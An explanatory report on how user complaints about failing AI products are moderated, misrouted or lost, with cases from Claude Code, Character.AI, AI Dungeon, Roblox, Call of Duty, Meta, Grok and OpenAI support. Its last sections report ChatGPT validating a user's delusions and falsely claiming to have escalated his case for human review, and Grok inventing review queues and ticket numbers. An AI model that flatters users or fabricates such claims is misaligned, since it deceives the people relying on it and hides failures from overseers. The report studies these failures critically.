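The dates help explain why users disagreed about what was wrong. Two of the faults overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. After 10 April, users with the latest version experienced none of the faults until the third began on 16 April. Users could therefore have been right to say on 12 April that Claude was back to normal and on 17 April that it was worse than ever.

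Anthropic had made the first change deliberately. Some users had complained that Claude thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and the company's tests suggested that less reasoning would make most tasks much faster while slightly reducing quality. It announced the new default in a message inside the program and later made the setting more visible, but most users kept the default. One programmer wrote on Hacker News that they hadn't known about the change until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that they lost perhaps a day of work as a result.

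The second change got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and the company's own daily use of the product. Engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. When Anthropic later asked its models to review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic had tested the third change for several weeks without noticing a problem. It found the loss of quality only when it ran a wider set of tests during the investigation, removing one line of the instructions at a time.

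### The GitHub issue of 2 April

The best-known complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, who filed an issue titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates" on Claude Code's tracker on 2 April. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, the issue was based on an analysis of 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which Claude runs a command or reads or edits a file. Within days the issue had more than 2,200 reactions and 293 comments, and The Register and PC Gamer had covered it.

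Claude Code stores session transcripts on the user's own computer, which let a customer assemble so much evidence. If moderators had deleted the issue, Laurenzo could have posted the same analysis elsewhere right away. Similarly, BrokenToasterOven had Sam's email in an inbox, where moderators could not delete it.

Laurenzo had used Claude to do the analysis, and the report was written in Claude's voice. One passage ended with "Please give me back my ability to think," which a participant in the Hacker News discussion *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks* found "a bit ironic". Using Claude also risked an error in the analysis, because the logs had a gap that it could easily have misread.

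Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, pointed to that gap in his reply. He thanked Laurenzo for the depth of the analysis, then explained that a setting with the date 12 February in its name had stopped the program from displaying Claude's reasoning. The setting "does not impact thinking itself", he wrote, but while it is on, the stored transcripts don't contain the reasoning either. An analyst who found less reasoning in the logs might therefore wrongly conclude that Claude was thinking less. Users could turn the display back on.

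According to the issue, Claude's reasoning had dropped by about 67% by late February. Cherny named two changes that could have contributed. On 9 February, with the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had introduced "adaptive thinking", in which the model sets how long it reasons. Anthropic had then lowered the default amount of reasoning, on 3 March according to Cherny and on 4 March according to the company's later account. Cherny defended the lower setting as a "sweet spot" for most users and offered to test a higher one for business customers.

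Anthropic restored the higher default for everyone on 7 April, five days after Laurenzo filed the issue, and later called lowering it "the wrong tradeoff". It credited customer feedback in general and did not say how much Laurenzo's issue had contributed.

### Where the issue and the postmortem disagree

Laurenzo was right that Claude Code had got worse. Two of the three faults were active on 2 April, and both affected Claude's reasoning, which Laurenzo had examined in the issue. Simon Willison, the programmer who had also followed Anthropic's earlier faults, concluded after the postmortem that the complaints were "grounded in real problems".

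The issue attributed the drop to updates in February, but the earliest change in Anthropic's postmortem is from 4 March. The lower default therefore can't explain a drop that had already happened by late February, even though Cherny listed it as one of two changes "in Feb". That leaves two possible explanations, which could both be true. One is adaptive thinking, which the postmortem doesn't include among the causes. The other is that reasoning was missing from the logs, which would make the February drop a measurement error. The program began to hide the reasoning at about the right time to cause such an error.

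In a later exchange with Cherny on Hacker News, one user reported that turning adaptive thinking off made a "huge amount of difference" and demanded that Anthropic make this the default. Another turned it off, got the same poor results, and gave Cherny the session identifiers so that he could look them up. These two conflicting anecdotes can't show whether adaptive thinking was at fault, particularly as the bug in idle sessions could have spoiled either test if it was still active. The identifiers were more useful than the opinions because they let Anthropic compare a complaint with its own records.

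The issue was still a useful failure report, because it drew attention to a real decline and gave Anthropic something specific to answer. Users can correctly notice that a product has got worse but be mistaken about when or why. A moderator who removed every report with a mistaken diagnosis would have removed this one.

Hiding the reasoning also affected what other users could report. One wrote on Hacker News that when Claude goes off track, its reasoning helps them understand what went wrong. Another said the reasoning had hinted at the cause of every failure they had found so far. Cherny said the reason for hiding it was speed, since the program no longer has to wait for summaries of the reasoning. Several participants suspected that Anthropic mainly wanted to stop competitors from training their own models on the reasoning.

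The displayed reasoning was never a complete record, however. Another participant quoted Anthropic's own research, which found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach an answer, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. But even incomplete reasoning can help users describe a fault, so a deployer can make failure reports vaguer by changing what the product displays, without moderating any posts.

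### What closing the issue did

The issue is now closed, though anyone can still read the analysis and the comments. It is not clear who closed it or what reason they gave.

Some users took it badly. When one person praised Cherny for responding with detailed questions, another replied that the discussion was "hidden in the comments of a niche forum" while the issue was "closed and whitewashed". The complaint suggests that the issue was closed while users were still sending evidence of the fault. If so, it was closed too early. Anyone browsing the tracker's default list of open issues would have missed the fullest account of the problem, and some of them probably filed their own reports.

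The word "whitewashed" overstates the evidence. Nobody in the exchange showed that Anthropic had deleted or rewritten any part of the issue, and by then the press had already covered it. Cherny also answered on Hacker News. Many of the replies there were hostile, and his employer couldn't remove them.

Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April, 50 days after the first of the three changes and 21 days after Laurenzo's issue. It attributed the delay to the difficulty of distinguishing three overlapping faults from ordinary variation, and the failed tests and reviews support that account. Closing the issue doesn't appear to have slowed the company, because engineers were already investigating and Cherny was collecting session identifiers elsewhere. However, it may have delayed other users in finding out whether anyone else had the same problems.

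Along with the postmortem, Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers and created an account on X to explain product decisions. It also promised to post the same explanations in "centralized threads on GitHub". These threads could save users from searching through hundreds of issues. But failures would be harder to discover if moderators also began closing individual reports and sending users to these threads instead, as with a megathread. Anthropic hasn't announced that it will do this.

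### Character.AI and Replika

Users of companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters, find it even harder to show that something is wrong. A programmer can point to code that doesn't run, but they may only be able to say that a character no longer seems like itself.

In June 2024, many Character.AI users complained on the subreddit r/CharacterAI that their chatbots no longer acted in character. 404 Media's *No Bot is Themselves Anymore* collected their complaints. One user, bardbqstard, talked to several versions of Astarion, a character from the game *Baldur's Gate*. Around 22 June, she noticed that the versions had become interchangeable. They remembered only the last message or two and got stuck asking whether they could ask a question. Another user's chatbot, based on a fighter from *Street Fighter*, refused to fight.

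The company told 404 Media that it hadn't made "any major changes". It said it was always testing small adjustments, so some users might have seen a test version, and that it would pass the feedback to its product team. It also pointed out that it banned pornography, which was a poor answer to the many people who said they weren't using the bots for that.

The suggestion about tests fits the complaints better than the company may have realised. Bardbqstard said that the bots had performed as well as she had ever seen at times in the weeks before the decline. Another user independently described being surprised by the bots for about a week, then having a few bad days. If Character.AI had given some users an improved version for a while and then withdrawn it, the end of the test would have seemed to them like a sudden fault. Other users would have noticed nothing and might have told them they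 were imagining it. Character.AI could have checked its records of who was in which test, but nothing in its statement suggests that it did.

404 Media found no sign that moderators had removed these complaints. The reporter could read them on the subreddit and contact people who had written them, so the failure report reached the press within days. The article doesn't give a confirmed cause. One complaint about the app's content filter spelled the word "f!lt3r", as people do when they expect software to block a term, which may suggest some caution among users. The spelling could equally have been a habit or a joke, and 404 Media doesn't mention any such block on the subreddit.

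The cause was clear in the case of Replika, another companion app. In 2023 the company made its filters for erotic roleplay stricter, and many users went into crisis when characters they had known for months or years seemed to reject them. The filter was probably working as the company intended, so a moderator could easily have treated these posts as policy complaints rather than failure reports, even though the harm they described was more serious than a chatbot repeating itself. 404 Media recalls the episode in its article on Character.AI but does not describe how Replika's community was moderated.

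The Character.AI complaints also changed as they spread. Shortly after the bots' decline, the investor Debarghya Das shared a screenshot on X in which a member of r/CharacterAI said they were leaving the app because they felt addicted to it. Das's post went viral, and many of the people who replied had never heard of Character.AI. They mostly judged its users' mental health and supposed addiction to pornography. The screenshot brought the community far more attention than bardbqstard's complaints about loops and lost memories had, but few of the newcomers asked what had happened to the bots.

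## What do cases from games and social networks show?

Games and social networks use AI to decide what people may write, whom they may talk to and whether they keep their accounts. When such a system makes a mistake, the user may lose the right to post because of the failure they want to report. The company that owns the system may also own the forum where people complain about it. If an anti-cheat program wrongly bans a player, for example, the ban may also cover the game's forum, whereas the Cursor customer misled by a support bot could still post anywhere.

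### AI Dungeon's filter

AI Dungeon is a text game in which players type what their character does and a language model writes what happens next. The Utah start-up Latitude launched it in December 2019 with a freely available OpenAI model, and in July 2020 added GPT-3, a stronger model that it paid OpenAI to use. Latitude was the deployer, but OpenAI could cut off the game's access to GPT-3.

On 26 April 2021, without telling players, Latitude switched on a filter meant to stop the game from producing sexual content about children. According to Utah Business, some players got the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" and started guessing why. The filter also flagged harmless stories. In Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), players complain that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In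 Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, which the filter flagged right after the player used a swear word. In another story, a mother couldn't hug her children goodbye before work. Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, told Vice that these flags were errors.

Complaints filled Twitter and the game's official Reddit and Discord communities. Many were objections to Latitude's plan to have staff read private stories that the filter had flagged, not reports of faults. But Vice also found plenty of wrongly flagged stories on the subreddit, so moderators had not purged them.

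Utah Business reports that discussion on one Discord server was so busy that moderators effectively shut the server for a time so they could sleep. It calls this server unofficial, while Wired describes the game's Discord community as official, so they may be referring to different servers. Players could still post on Reddit and Twitter, and the press was already covering the filter, so the closure probably didn't delay anyone's discovery of the filter's mistakes.

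Players also posted stories that the filter should have caught but didn't. These are much harder to share than a screenshot about a laptop, because they may contain sexual text about a child, which moderators have good reason to take down. A public community will therefore tend to show a filter's false alarms more fully than its misses.

### What the players found, and OpenAI's part

The first version of the filter also banned players automatically, some of them wrongly. Latitude admits this in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, and also describes a more serious failure. Community members found unsafe material in the text Latitude had used to train the model further for the game. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's underlying model contained unsafe data too. The game had been generating prohibited content in people's stories, and Latitude had banned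 some players for passages they didn't write.

Players had noticed signs of this long before. Within days of the launch, Walton acknowledged on the official subreddit that the game brought up sexual themes unprompted. According to Wired, players also posted in the early months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. OpenAI says it discovered the problem in April 2021 through a new monitoring system, about a year after related reports became public.

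The early reports concerned an older model, and OpenAI's monitoring had found players who steered the game towards such scenes with their own words. Even so, the reports were a reason to check what the model did on its own before punishing anyone. Wired doesn't mention anyone removing these posts. The delay seems to have happened because companies didn't act on what players had written, as with the complaints about ChatGPT's flattery.

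Latitude and OpenAI give different accounts of the filter. Latitude says it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories and raised the matter with OpenAI on its own initiative. OpenAI then changed its content policy and let Latitude choose between building a filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's own, which blocked sex and fantasy violence altogether. Latitude says it rushed out a filter because "the risk of getting shut down was real." OpenAI says that its monitoring came first and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. Until then, OpenAI had required most of its customers to use its filters but had exempted Latitude.

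In both versions, OpenAI pressed for quick action. Players complained in communities built around Latitude's game, but the deadline came from OpenAI, a supplier that didn't run those communities. A deployer can leave every complaint up and still be unable to fix the fault, because part of it lies in a model the deployer only rents.

Latitude stopped reading private stories in August 2021 and later changed its main AI supplier. It now says that its system doesn't depend on a single supplier, that no human moderates unpublished stories and that players rarely have trouble with the filters. Some players had already left. According to Utah Business, the Discord server of NovelAI, a planned rival, grew from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days. The server gave Latitude's critics a place to meet that Latitude didn't control.

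### Roblox's age checks

Roblox is a platform where people, many of them children, build games and play each other's. Under pressure from lawsuits over adults who used it to groom children, the company made a face check compulsory for chat. The rule began in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands in December 2025 and spread worldwide in January 2026. Software from the company Persona estimates the user's age from a video selfie. Roblox then assigns the user to one of six age groups: under 9, 9–12, 13–15, 16–17, 18–20, or 21 and over. Users can chat with their own group and nearby ones.

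According to Roblox's *A New Era of Safety* (2026), an outside test of the age-estimation software found a mean absolute error of 1.4 years for users under 18, meaning that estimates were too high or too low by an average of 1.4 years. The 16–17 group spans only two years, so an error of that size in either direction would put someone on their 17th birthday in the wrong group, at 15.6 or 18.4. The figure therefore suggests that misplaced teenagers should be common, though an average can't show how common.

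Users quickly reported several kinds of failure. The table combines examples from Engadget's *Roblox's age verification system is reportedly a trainwreck* and MediaPost's *Roblox Age-Verification Faces Widespread Criticism*, which both draw on a Wired investigation.

| What happened | Where the fault probably lay |
|---|---|
| The check put a 23-year-old in the 16–17 group and an 18-year-old in the 13–15 group | The software estimated too low an age |
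| A child drew wrinkles and stubble on his face and passed as 21 or over; another held up a photo of the singer Kurt Cobain | The software accepted a disguise or a picture |
| Children landed in the 21-and-over group after their parents did the check | The software may have judged the face correctly, but it was the wrong person's face |
| Sellers offered accounts already verified as children's for about $4 | The check did not establish who would use the account later |

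A user who wrote only that a child was in an adult group could have encountered any of these except the first. The remedies differ, because a more accurate age estimate would not stop a parent from taking the test or a stranger from buying the account.

Roblox's chief safety officer, Matt Kaufman, answered that "you can't flip a switch while building something that hasn't existed before". He said that tens of millions of users had completed the check and that the company was pleased with the rollout. Roblox conceded that checks completed by parents had led to children being classed as adults, and said it was working on a solution.

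### Did Roblox leave the evidence standing?

Much of the criticism appeared on Roblox's official developer forum, where people who build games on the platform talk to each other and to staff. Engadget found thousands of negative comments there. One developer had posted a graph in which the share of players using chat fell from about 90% to 36.5%. Many players had not taken the check, so the drop doesn't measure misclassification, but an embarrassed company might still prefer to hide it.

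The forum also contained an early warning. In *Age Checks to Access Chat, Studio Team Create, and Links on Roblox*, the discussion that followed the November 2025 announcement, a user wrote that the scan had put a 17-year-old friend in the wrong group. The report isn't conclusive, because the friend's result was "13+", which may have been a broader label than the later groups. The post was still readable after the failures became news, as were the hostile replies to Roblox's *An Update on Our Age Check to Chat Fast Follow Roadmap*, from late January. In one reply, which had 351 likes, a user wrote that the update "keeps putting people in the wrong age groups". In another, a user asked the company, "Are you deaf?" In April users were still adding complaints to *Age Check Requirement to Chat Now Live Globally*.

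Neither Engadget nor MediaPost mentions a removed thread. Moderators may have taken down individual replies, and a passing remark in the November discussion suggests that Roblox had used slow mode, which makes people wait between posts. But Roblox left up several long threads about the failures, two of which it had started itself, so it probably was not trying to hide them. Reporters used the forum as evidence, and Destructoid reported that complaints also spread through the RobloxHelp subreddit.

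The surviving threads are less informative about AI errors than their length suggests. Most replies to Roblox (2025), the original announcement, reject face scans on principle or predict that chat will die, and relatively few describe a wrong result. The thousands of negative comments therefore don't show that thousands of users were misclassified. One participant in the January thread said the scan had judged their age correctly and pointed out that people seldom post when it works.

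Roblox kept the complaints visible but did not act on all of them. It had promised that users would be able to repeat the check through their settings. On 30 January it edited the promise, limiting the option to people whom the face scan had placed in a group over 18. This could help a child whom the software took for an adult, but the 23-year-old in the 16–17 group would have needed an identity document. Roblox later told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that the reset for adults was available once and that parents could correct a child's age once.

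By spring the company had also begun to require new age checks when someone's behaviour didn't match their age group, according to Roblox's *An Update on Our Age Check to Chat Fast-Follow Roadmap* (2026). In January, a user had asked what would happen to the many adults who play *Adopt Me*, a game made for children. If the behavioural system mistakes these adults for children, that will be a new kind of failure for them to report.

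People whose age Roblox's software gets wrong may have trouble reporting the error on the company's developer forum. Since 18 March 2026, Roblox's *Age Requirements for DevForum & Community Forums* have barred people from posting there unless they pass an age check as 13 or over, though anyone can still read the forum. A 14-year-old whom the software estimates to be 12 can't describe the error there until a parent or an identity document corrects it. People who refuse the scan, including some of its firmest critics, can't post either.

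Roblox said the rule was for safety, and the forum had always been closed to under-13s. The rule doesn't remove existing posts, and nothing suggests that Roblox adopted it to hide mistakes. But the age check now helps determine who can report its mistakes on the official forum, so a drop in complaints from teenagers there won't show that the software has improved.

The chat rules can also disrupt reports about the games themselves. One developer wrote in the November thread that half the players of *Ultimate Mining Tycoon* would be unable to give feedback in the game, and that the team would have to send them to Discord. Roblox has since planned a help desk that would let players contact developers again, but privately, through support tickets about bugs and bans.

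Investors who say they lost $48 million when Roblox's share price fell have brought a proposed class action over the company's age checks, according to Law360's *2 Firms To Lead Roblox Age-Verification Investor Action*. If the case gets far enough, Roblox may have to produce internal records of how often the checks failed.

### False bans in Call of Duty

Activision, the publisher of the shooting game *Call of Duty*, uses an automated program called Ricochet to find and ban cheats. On 3 October 2024 a streamer known as BobbyPoff received a permanent ban. He spent about two weeks appealing and publicly denying that he had cheated. Then Activision restored his account. The company announced that it had disabled a "workaround" in its detection system and restored all the affected accounts, which it said were few.

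PC Gamer's *Activision says it fixed a 'workaround' in Call of Duty anti-cheat* reports an explanation from cheat makers. Ricochet supposedly searched the memory of players' computers for text associated with known cheating programs, including the words "Trigger Bot". An attacker could therefore get a player banned by sending them a message such as "Nice Trigger Bot", which put the phrase in their computer's memory. PC Gamer could not confirm this but thought it consistent with Activision's statement. If the explanation is right, the fault lay in simple text matching, not machine learning. A wrongly banned player is in the same position either way, because the company treats the program's result as evidence of guilt.

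The number of victims is disputed. A hacker called Vizor claimed responsibility for "thousands upon thousands" of false bans, according to GamesRadar+'s *Call of Duty hacker says "I had my fun"*. Activision had reason to understate the number, and Vizor to exaggerate it. Vizor also said the trick could have continued for years if the targets had been "random players and no one famous". That claim is plausible despite Vizor's reason to boast, because BobbyPoff had an audience that could notice his case, while an unknown player who protests a ban sounds the same as a cheater who has been caught.

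A post on X later explained the trick publicly. According to Insider Gaming's *Exploit Reveals RICOCHET Anti-Cheat has Falsely Banned Thousands of Players*, Activision had apparently already learned of the trick, so the post probably did not prompt the fix. Whether BobbyPoff's protests prompted it is unknown.

### Rules against discussing bans

Some official communities forbid the conversation that might expose such a fault. Blizzard, Activision's sister company, has these rules for the forums of its own games, which do not include *Call of Duty*:

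- A player whom Blizzard suspends or bans from a game loses access to the forums too.
- Nobody may start a thread about a penalty against a player or post the player's emails with Blizzard's staff about it.
- A banned player who gets someone else to post for them can receive a permanent forum ban.
- Players must send information about cheats and hacks to a private email address and keep it off the forum.

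Suppose the "Trigger Bot" trick had gotten a hundred players banned in a game with these rules. Each would have known only that the program had reported a cheat that wasn't on their computer. Few would have thought to mention a rude chat remark in an appeal, because such remarks are so common. If the players could have compared their last matches, they might have noticed that the same two words appeared shortly before every ban. Under the rules, only the company could make that comparison, and only if its staff read the appeals side by side.

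Companies have decent reasons for such rules. Cheaters also claim to be innocent, and a company can't rebut them in public without revealing private chat logs or teaching cheat makers how its detection works. Threads about bans can also turn into attacks on whoever reported the player. A narrower rule that let players describe their own bans but not name other players could solve much of this. The company would still be unable to answer some false claims, but wrongly banned players could at least find each other.

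Users help enforce Blizzard's rule. In the thread *Disciplinary actions*, one participant tells another that moderators will remove the discussion unless it moves to the customer support section. In *What am I allowed to say on the forums?*, a player explains that bans "should be appealed privately" and predicts that the thread will disappear. Both threads contain readable posts, so moderators don't catch everything, but a newcomer who reads them may decide not to post.

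The rule also affected people whose complaint had nothing to do with cheating. In an older dispute over *Diablo 3*, which let players trade items for real money, some players lost money when Blizzard suspended their accounts, and they then lost access to the forum. CinemaBlend's *Diablo 3 Forum Bans Continue To Make Headlines* asked, "[W]here else would you go to talk about these issues?" Press coverage like this article was one other way for the complaints to become known.

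Roblox may have been less tolerant of complaints about bans than of complaints about age checks. In *Roblox's Moderation Needs To Be Fixed*, a user says that a discussion of moderation problems on the developer forum ended and, they think, was moved to a section only regulars can see. The user and two others who had posted there were logged out and could not log back in because Roblox had terminated their main accounts. This could have been retaliation or the ordinary effect of a terminated account on a forum that uses the same login. Either way, three people who said Roblox had punished them by mistake could no longer make that complaint on the forum.

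### Wrongful suspensions at Meta

Social networks raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a suspended person's friends, customers and people in the same situation are often on the network. In 2025 many users of Facebook and Instagram said that Meta, which owns both, had suspended them by mistake. Some had received notices accusing them of child sexual exploitation. Meta acknowledged a technical error that had suspended some Facebook groups, but denied a wider problem with personal accounts. It restored several people's accounts after journalists asked about them.

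Many users blamed AI moderation. This is plausible because Meta relies heavily on automated enforcement, but outsiders couldn't tell whether a given decision came from one faulty model, several, or human reviewers. Suspended users couldn't use their own Facebook or Instagram accounts to work it out together, so they met on Reddit. They also signed an online petition, along with tens of thousands of others. The petition showed that many people were angry, but it didn't establish that the suspensions were wrong.

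The accusation itself probably kept other people quiet, because someone wrongly accused of exploiting children may not want to attach their name to a complaint, even to deny the accusation. Reddit allows pseudonyms, which makes speaking up easier but makes each person's story harder to check. Journalists, unlike the users, could put individual cases to Meta and see whether it reversed its decisions.

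In a later settlement on age checks, Meta agreed to regular outside audits of how well its age-checking technology works, with targets for how often it mistakes minors for adults, according to PBS's *Amid legal battles, social media companies are trying harder to know*. When Meta removes someone as under 13, it will also check the ages of that person's friends, so mistaking an adult for a child could bring the adult's friends under suspicion. Auditors can look for such errors in the company's records without waiting for removed users to find somewhere to complain.

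### X and Grok

Most deployers can't delete what users write about their products on X. xAI, which developed the chatbot Grok, is an exception because it bought X in March 2025, and Elon Musk controls both. Grok also answers users in public posts on X, so its failures appear on the same site as the complaints about them.

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions. In July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI removed posts, temporarily restricted the bot, and later apologised, explaining that a faulty update had made Grok echo users' extremist posts.

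Here the company deleted the failure itself rather than a user's report of it. It had an obvious reason, since the posts were abusive. Users had already taken screenshots and the press had reported on the posts, so the failure became known anyway, but the removal made it harder to measure. A screenshot preserves one answer, usually the most shocking, while the full set of posts would show how often Grok wrote such things and what had prompted them.

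Researchers might once have collected that set as it appeared, but X ended free access to its data interface in 2023. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The restrictions let X, which runs Grok, decide within legal limits who can study Grok's public mistakes in bulk. X introduced them before Grok's worst failures, so it can't have designed them to hide those failures. Studies that search X for reports of other companies' AI failures depend on the same access.

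### Steam's discussions and reviews

Steam, Valve's PC game store, divides moderation power between Valve and game developers. Each game has a discussion board that its developer can moderate, including by deleting threads. Developers can also answer or flag reviews of their games, but Valve decides whether to delete them. A player who fears that a developer will remove a complaint about an AI feature can post it as a review instead.

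On a discussion board, players can ask each other which version they have and what they did before the fault appeared, as Cursor's users did when they traced the logouts. Reviewers mostly give their opinions separately, so reviews can show that many customers became unhappy in the same week without showing why.

Latitude could not delete bad reviews of its game AI Dungeon on Google Play. The game's rating there, once as high as 4.8, had fallen to 2.6 about three weeks after Latitude introduced its filter. But players were deliberately driving the rating down. A one-star score could also have been a response to a false flag, a wrongful ban or staff reading private stories, so anyone who wanted to know what the filter was getting wrong had to read the subreddit.

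Like Steam's developers, people who build games on Roblox have some power over what appears in their own communities, where they can choose words to block. In the new forums, a post containing a blocked word stays visible to its author but is hidden from everyone else, with no specific notice, according to Roblox's *Introducing Blocked Words*. One user welcomed the tool as a way to stop advertisements. A developer could also block the name of a faulty feature, and players who reported it might not notice that their posts were hidden, as with removals on Reddit.

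## What happens to failures reported privately to customer support?

Moderators who remove a complaint from a company's forum sometimes refer the user who posted it to customer support, as the automatic reply on OpenAI's forum did. The deployer may learn of the failure sooner this way, if someone there recognises the ticket as a failure report. Support tickets are private, so other users and researchers don't learn of the failure unless the user also reports it publicly.

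### From the chat window to a closed ticket

At OpenAI, a ticket usually starts in a chat window on the help site. According to OpenAI's *How can I contact support?*, a virtual assistant answers first, and if a human agent joins later, the agent needs details from the user to route the request. OpenAI also has a phone line, which an AI agent answers. OpenAI's *AI phone support* explains that this agent can't submit a report, connect the caller to a person or escalate a case to staff with more authority or expertise. If the agent directs a caller to another channel, OpenAI receives the report only if the caller files it there.

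Software then sorts the tickets. *Empowering teams to unlock insights faster at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes classifiers (programs that assign items to categories) that organise millions of tickets a year by product area and theme. Staff can ask GPT-5 a question about the tickets and get a report within minutes, a task that once took a data scientist weeks. For example, when business customers were slow to adopt one feature, staff used the tickets to find a bug in its set-up process.

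A safety failure can easily end up in the wrong category. The Claude Code bug that drained users' allowances looked like a billing problem, and users report other failures along with a billing request. Suppose a parent writes that a chatbot gave their child dangerous advice and asks for a refund. According to *Improving support with every interaction at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2025), the company's support agents can handle refunds automatically. If the software pays the refund and closes the ticket, perhaps nobody at the company will read about the advice.

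OpenAI's human support staff can catch such mistakes by flagging conversations that should become test cases and proposing new classifiers when they notice a new pattern. This works only if one of them sees the ticket and understands it. The company also tests whether support replies solve the problem politely, clearly and consistently, but a polite and accurate answer to the wrong question could pass most of that test.

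The last step is closing the ticket, which can happen even if the user isn't satisfied. The software company Intercom counts a conversation with its support bot, Fin, as resolved if the user confirms that the bot helped or stops replying without asking for a human. An Intercom customer describes this rule in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026). Intercom reverses the count if the user reopens the same conversation, but not if they send an email three days later instead. Another customer, in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), warns that silence is not "a very safe indicator" of a solved problem. Other companies may count differently.

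Two users of OpenAI's support describe reports that went nowhere:

- In *Are bug reports welcome or are users just sent away?*, an older thread on OpenAI's forum, a programmer reported a bug six times through the help chat. Each time a person replied with the same unrelated links and ended the conversation.
- Iglovikov (2026), in *OpenAI's Support Is an AI*, describes asking about a faulty activation in OpenAI's fund for open-source projects. An AI agent repeated the fund's documentation, lost track of earlier messages and eventually fell back on a template.

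These individual complaints can't show how often OpenAI's support fails. But the programmer got the useless replies from a person, so replacing AI agents with humans wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

### Allan Brooks's report to OpenAI

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, the founder of a recruiting business in Ontario, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over about three weeks and 300 hours of conversation, the chatbot convinced him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. It urged him to warn the US National Security Agency and other authorities. Brooks asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his suit against OpenAI. He finally described the discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to 0%.

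With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the whole exchange, which ran to more than a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reconstructs how Brooks tried to report the exchange.

Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know, and it replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When Brooks doubted this, it claimed that his words of distress had automatically raised a flag and that it had raised another itself. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it said the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". ChatGPT had made all of this up. It can't request a human review or see whether OpenAI's systems have flagged a conversation, Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.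 Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years but found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added the ability to escalate conversations. OpenAI told him it had not, Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team to "formally report a deeply troubling experience". He said that it had severely affected him psychologically, and that ChatGPT had told him to contact government agencies and encouraged him to build science-fiction weapons. He offered the full transcripts and warned that other people might not escape in time.

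Brooks reported psychological harm. After some automated messages, support explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it had stored about him. Brooks replied that this was "not about personality changes" and asked support to pass the case to the company's safety or legal staff. Support then sent a general explanation of why chatbots make things up and advised him to give bad answers a thumbs-down.

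A support agent eventually recognised the problem. According to the complaint, the agent wrote that Brooks's experience went beyond typical errors and showed "a critical failure in the safeguards". The complaint also says it took several emails to reach a person, but Adler describes the advice about names as a personal reply, and Nolan blames human support staff for the generic answers. It is therefore unclear whether a person or a program misread the first report.

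Brooks's report was especially useful because his delusions began in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering April version of GPT-4o. The transcripts would have shown that the rollback had not solved the problem. OpenAI's leaders already knew what such a case might look like because they had received emails in March that led to an inquiry. Brooks's message was more detailed than those emails, but support responded with advice about settings.

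OpenAI's leaders had already heard of the general problem, but the misfiled ticket may have delayed their realizing that it persisted after the rollback. Testing this would require knowing when OpenAI's safety staff first saw Brooks's report or a similar one.

OpenAI could also have measured the problem in the transcripts with classifiers that it had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and released publicly. Adler ran them on one of Brooks's conversations, which contained more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. They flagged about 83% of its messages for excessive validation, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for telling Brooks that he was unique. The rates varied between conversations, and this one had gone badly wrong. OpenAI would also have to check how often the classifiers flag harmless conversations to know whether they would be useful for detecting harmful ones.

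When Nolan asked about Adler's findings, OpenAI replied that the exchange involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. Its reply did not address the support team's responses.

### Chatbots that promise to pass reports on

Brooks was suspicious enough to contact support himself. A more trusting user would have stopped after ChatGPT's assurance that a human would review the conversation. Adler mentions another distressed user, who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives and who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025.

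Grok seems to have kept up a similar pretence for months. *Scheming in the wild* describes what it told a user about suggested edits to Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok's maker, xAI, produces with AI. Grok invented review queues, ticket numbers, waiting times of 48–72 hours and ways of escalating suggestions to human teams, and admitted the deception when the user confronted it. The evidence is a post on X, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the reports they collected may be fake, although they tried to filter those out. The Brooks case is better documented because Adler had the entire transcript and checked the chatbot's claim with OpenAI.

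Grokipedia has a system for suggesting edits, but in 2026 those suggestions may have had little effect. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, examined 34,519 pages that had received a total of 225,496 suggestions. It found none that Grokipedia had accepted or rejected in the previous three months. An apparent mass rewrite of the encyclopedia on 14 March had also changed the log. Some suggestions once listed as accepted now appeared as rejected because the passages they referred to no longer existed, so the log was not a reliable record of how xAI had handled corrections.

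A user who is falsely told by a chatbot that a report is under review has no reason to send another, unlike the Cursor customers who were angry enough to complain after its support bot misled them about a rule. The user waits while the company deploying the chatbot receives nothing, and outsiders can't distinguish this user from one who never had a problem. The company could find these users by searching its chatbot conversations for requests to report a fault, which would also uncover the faults themselves.

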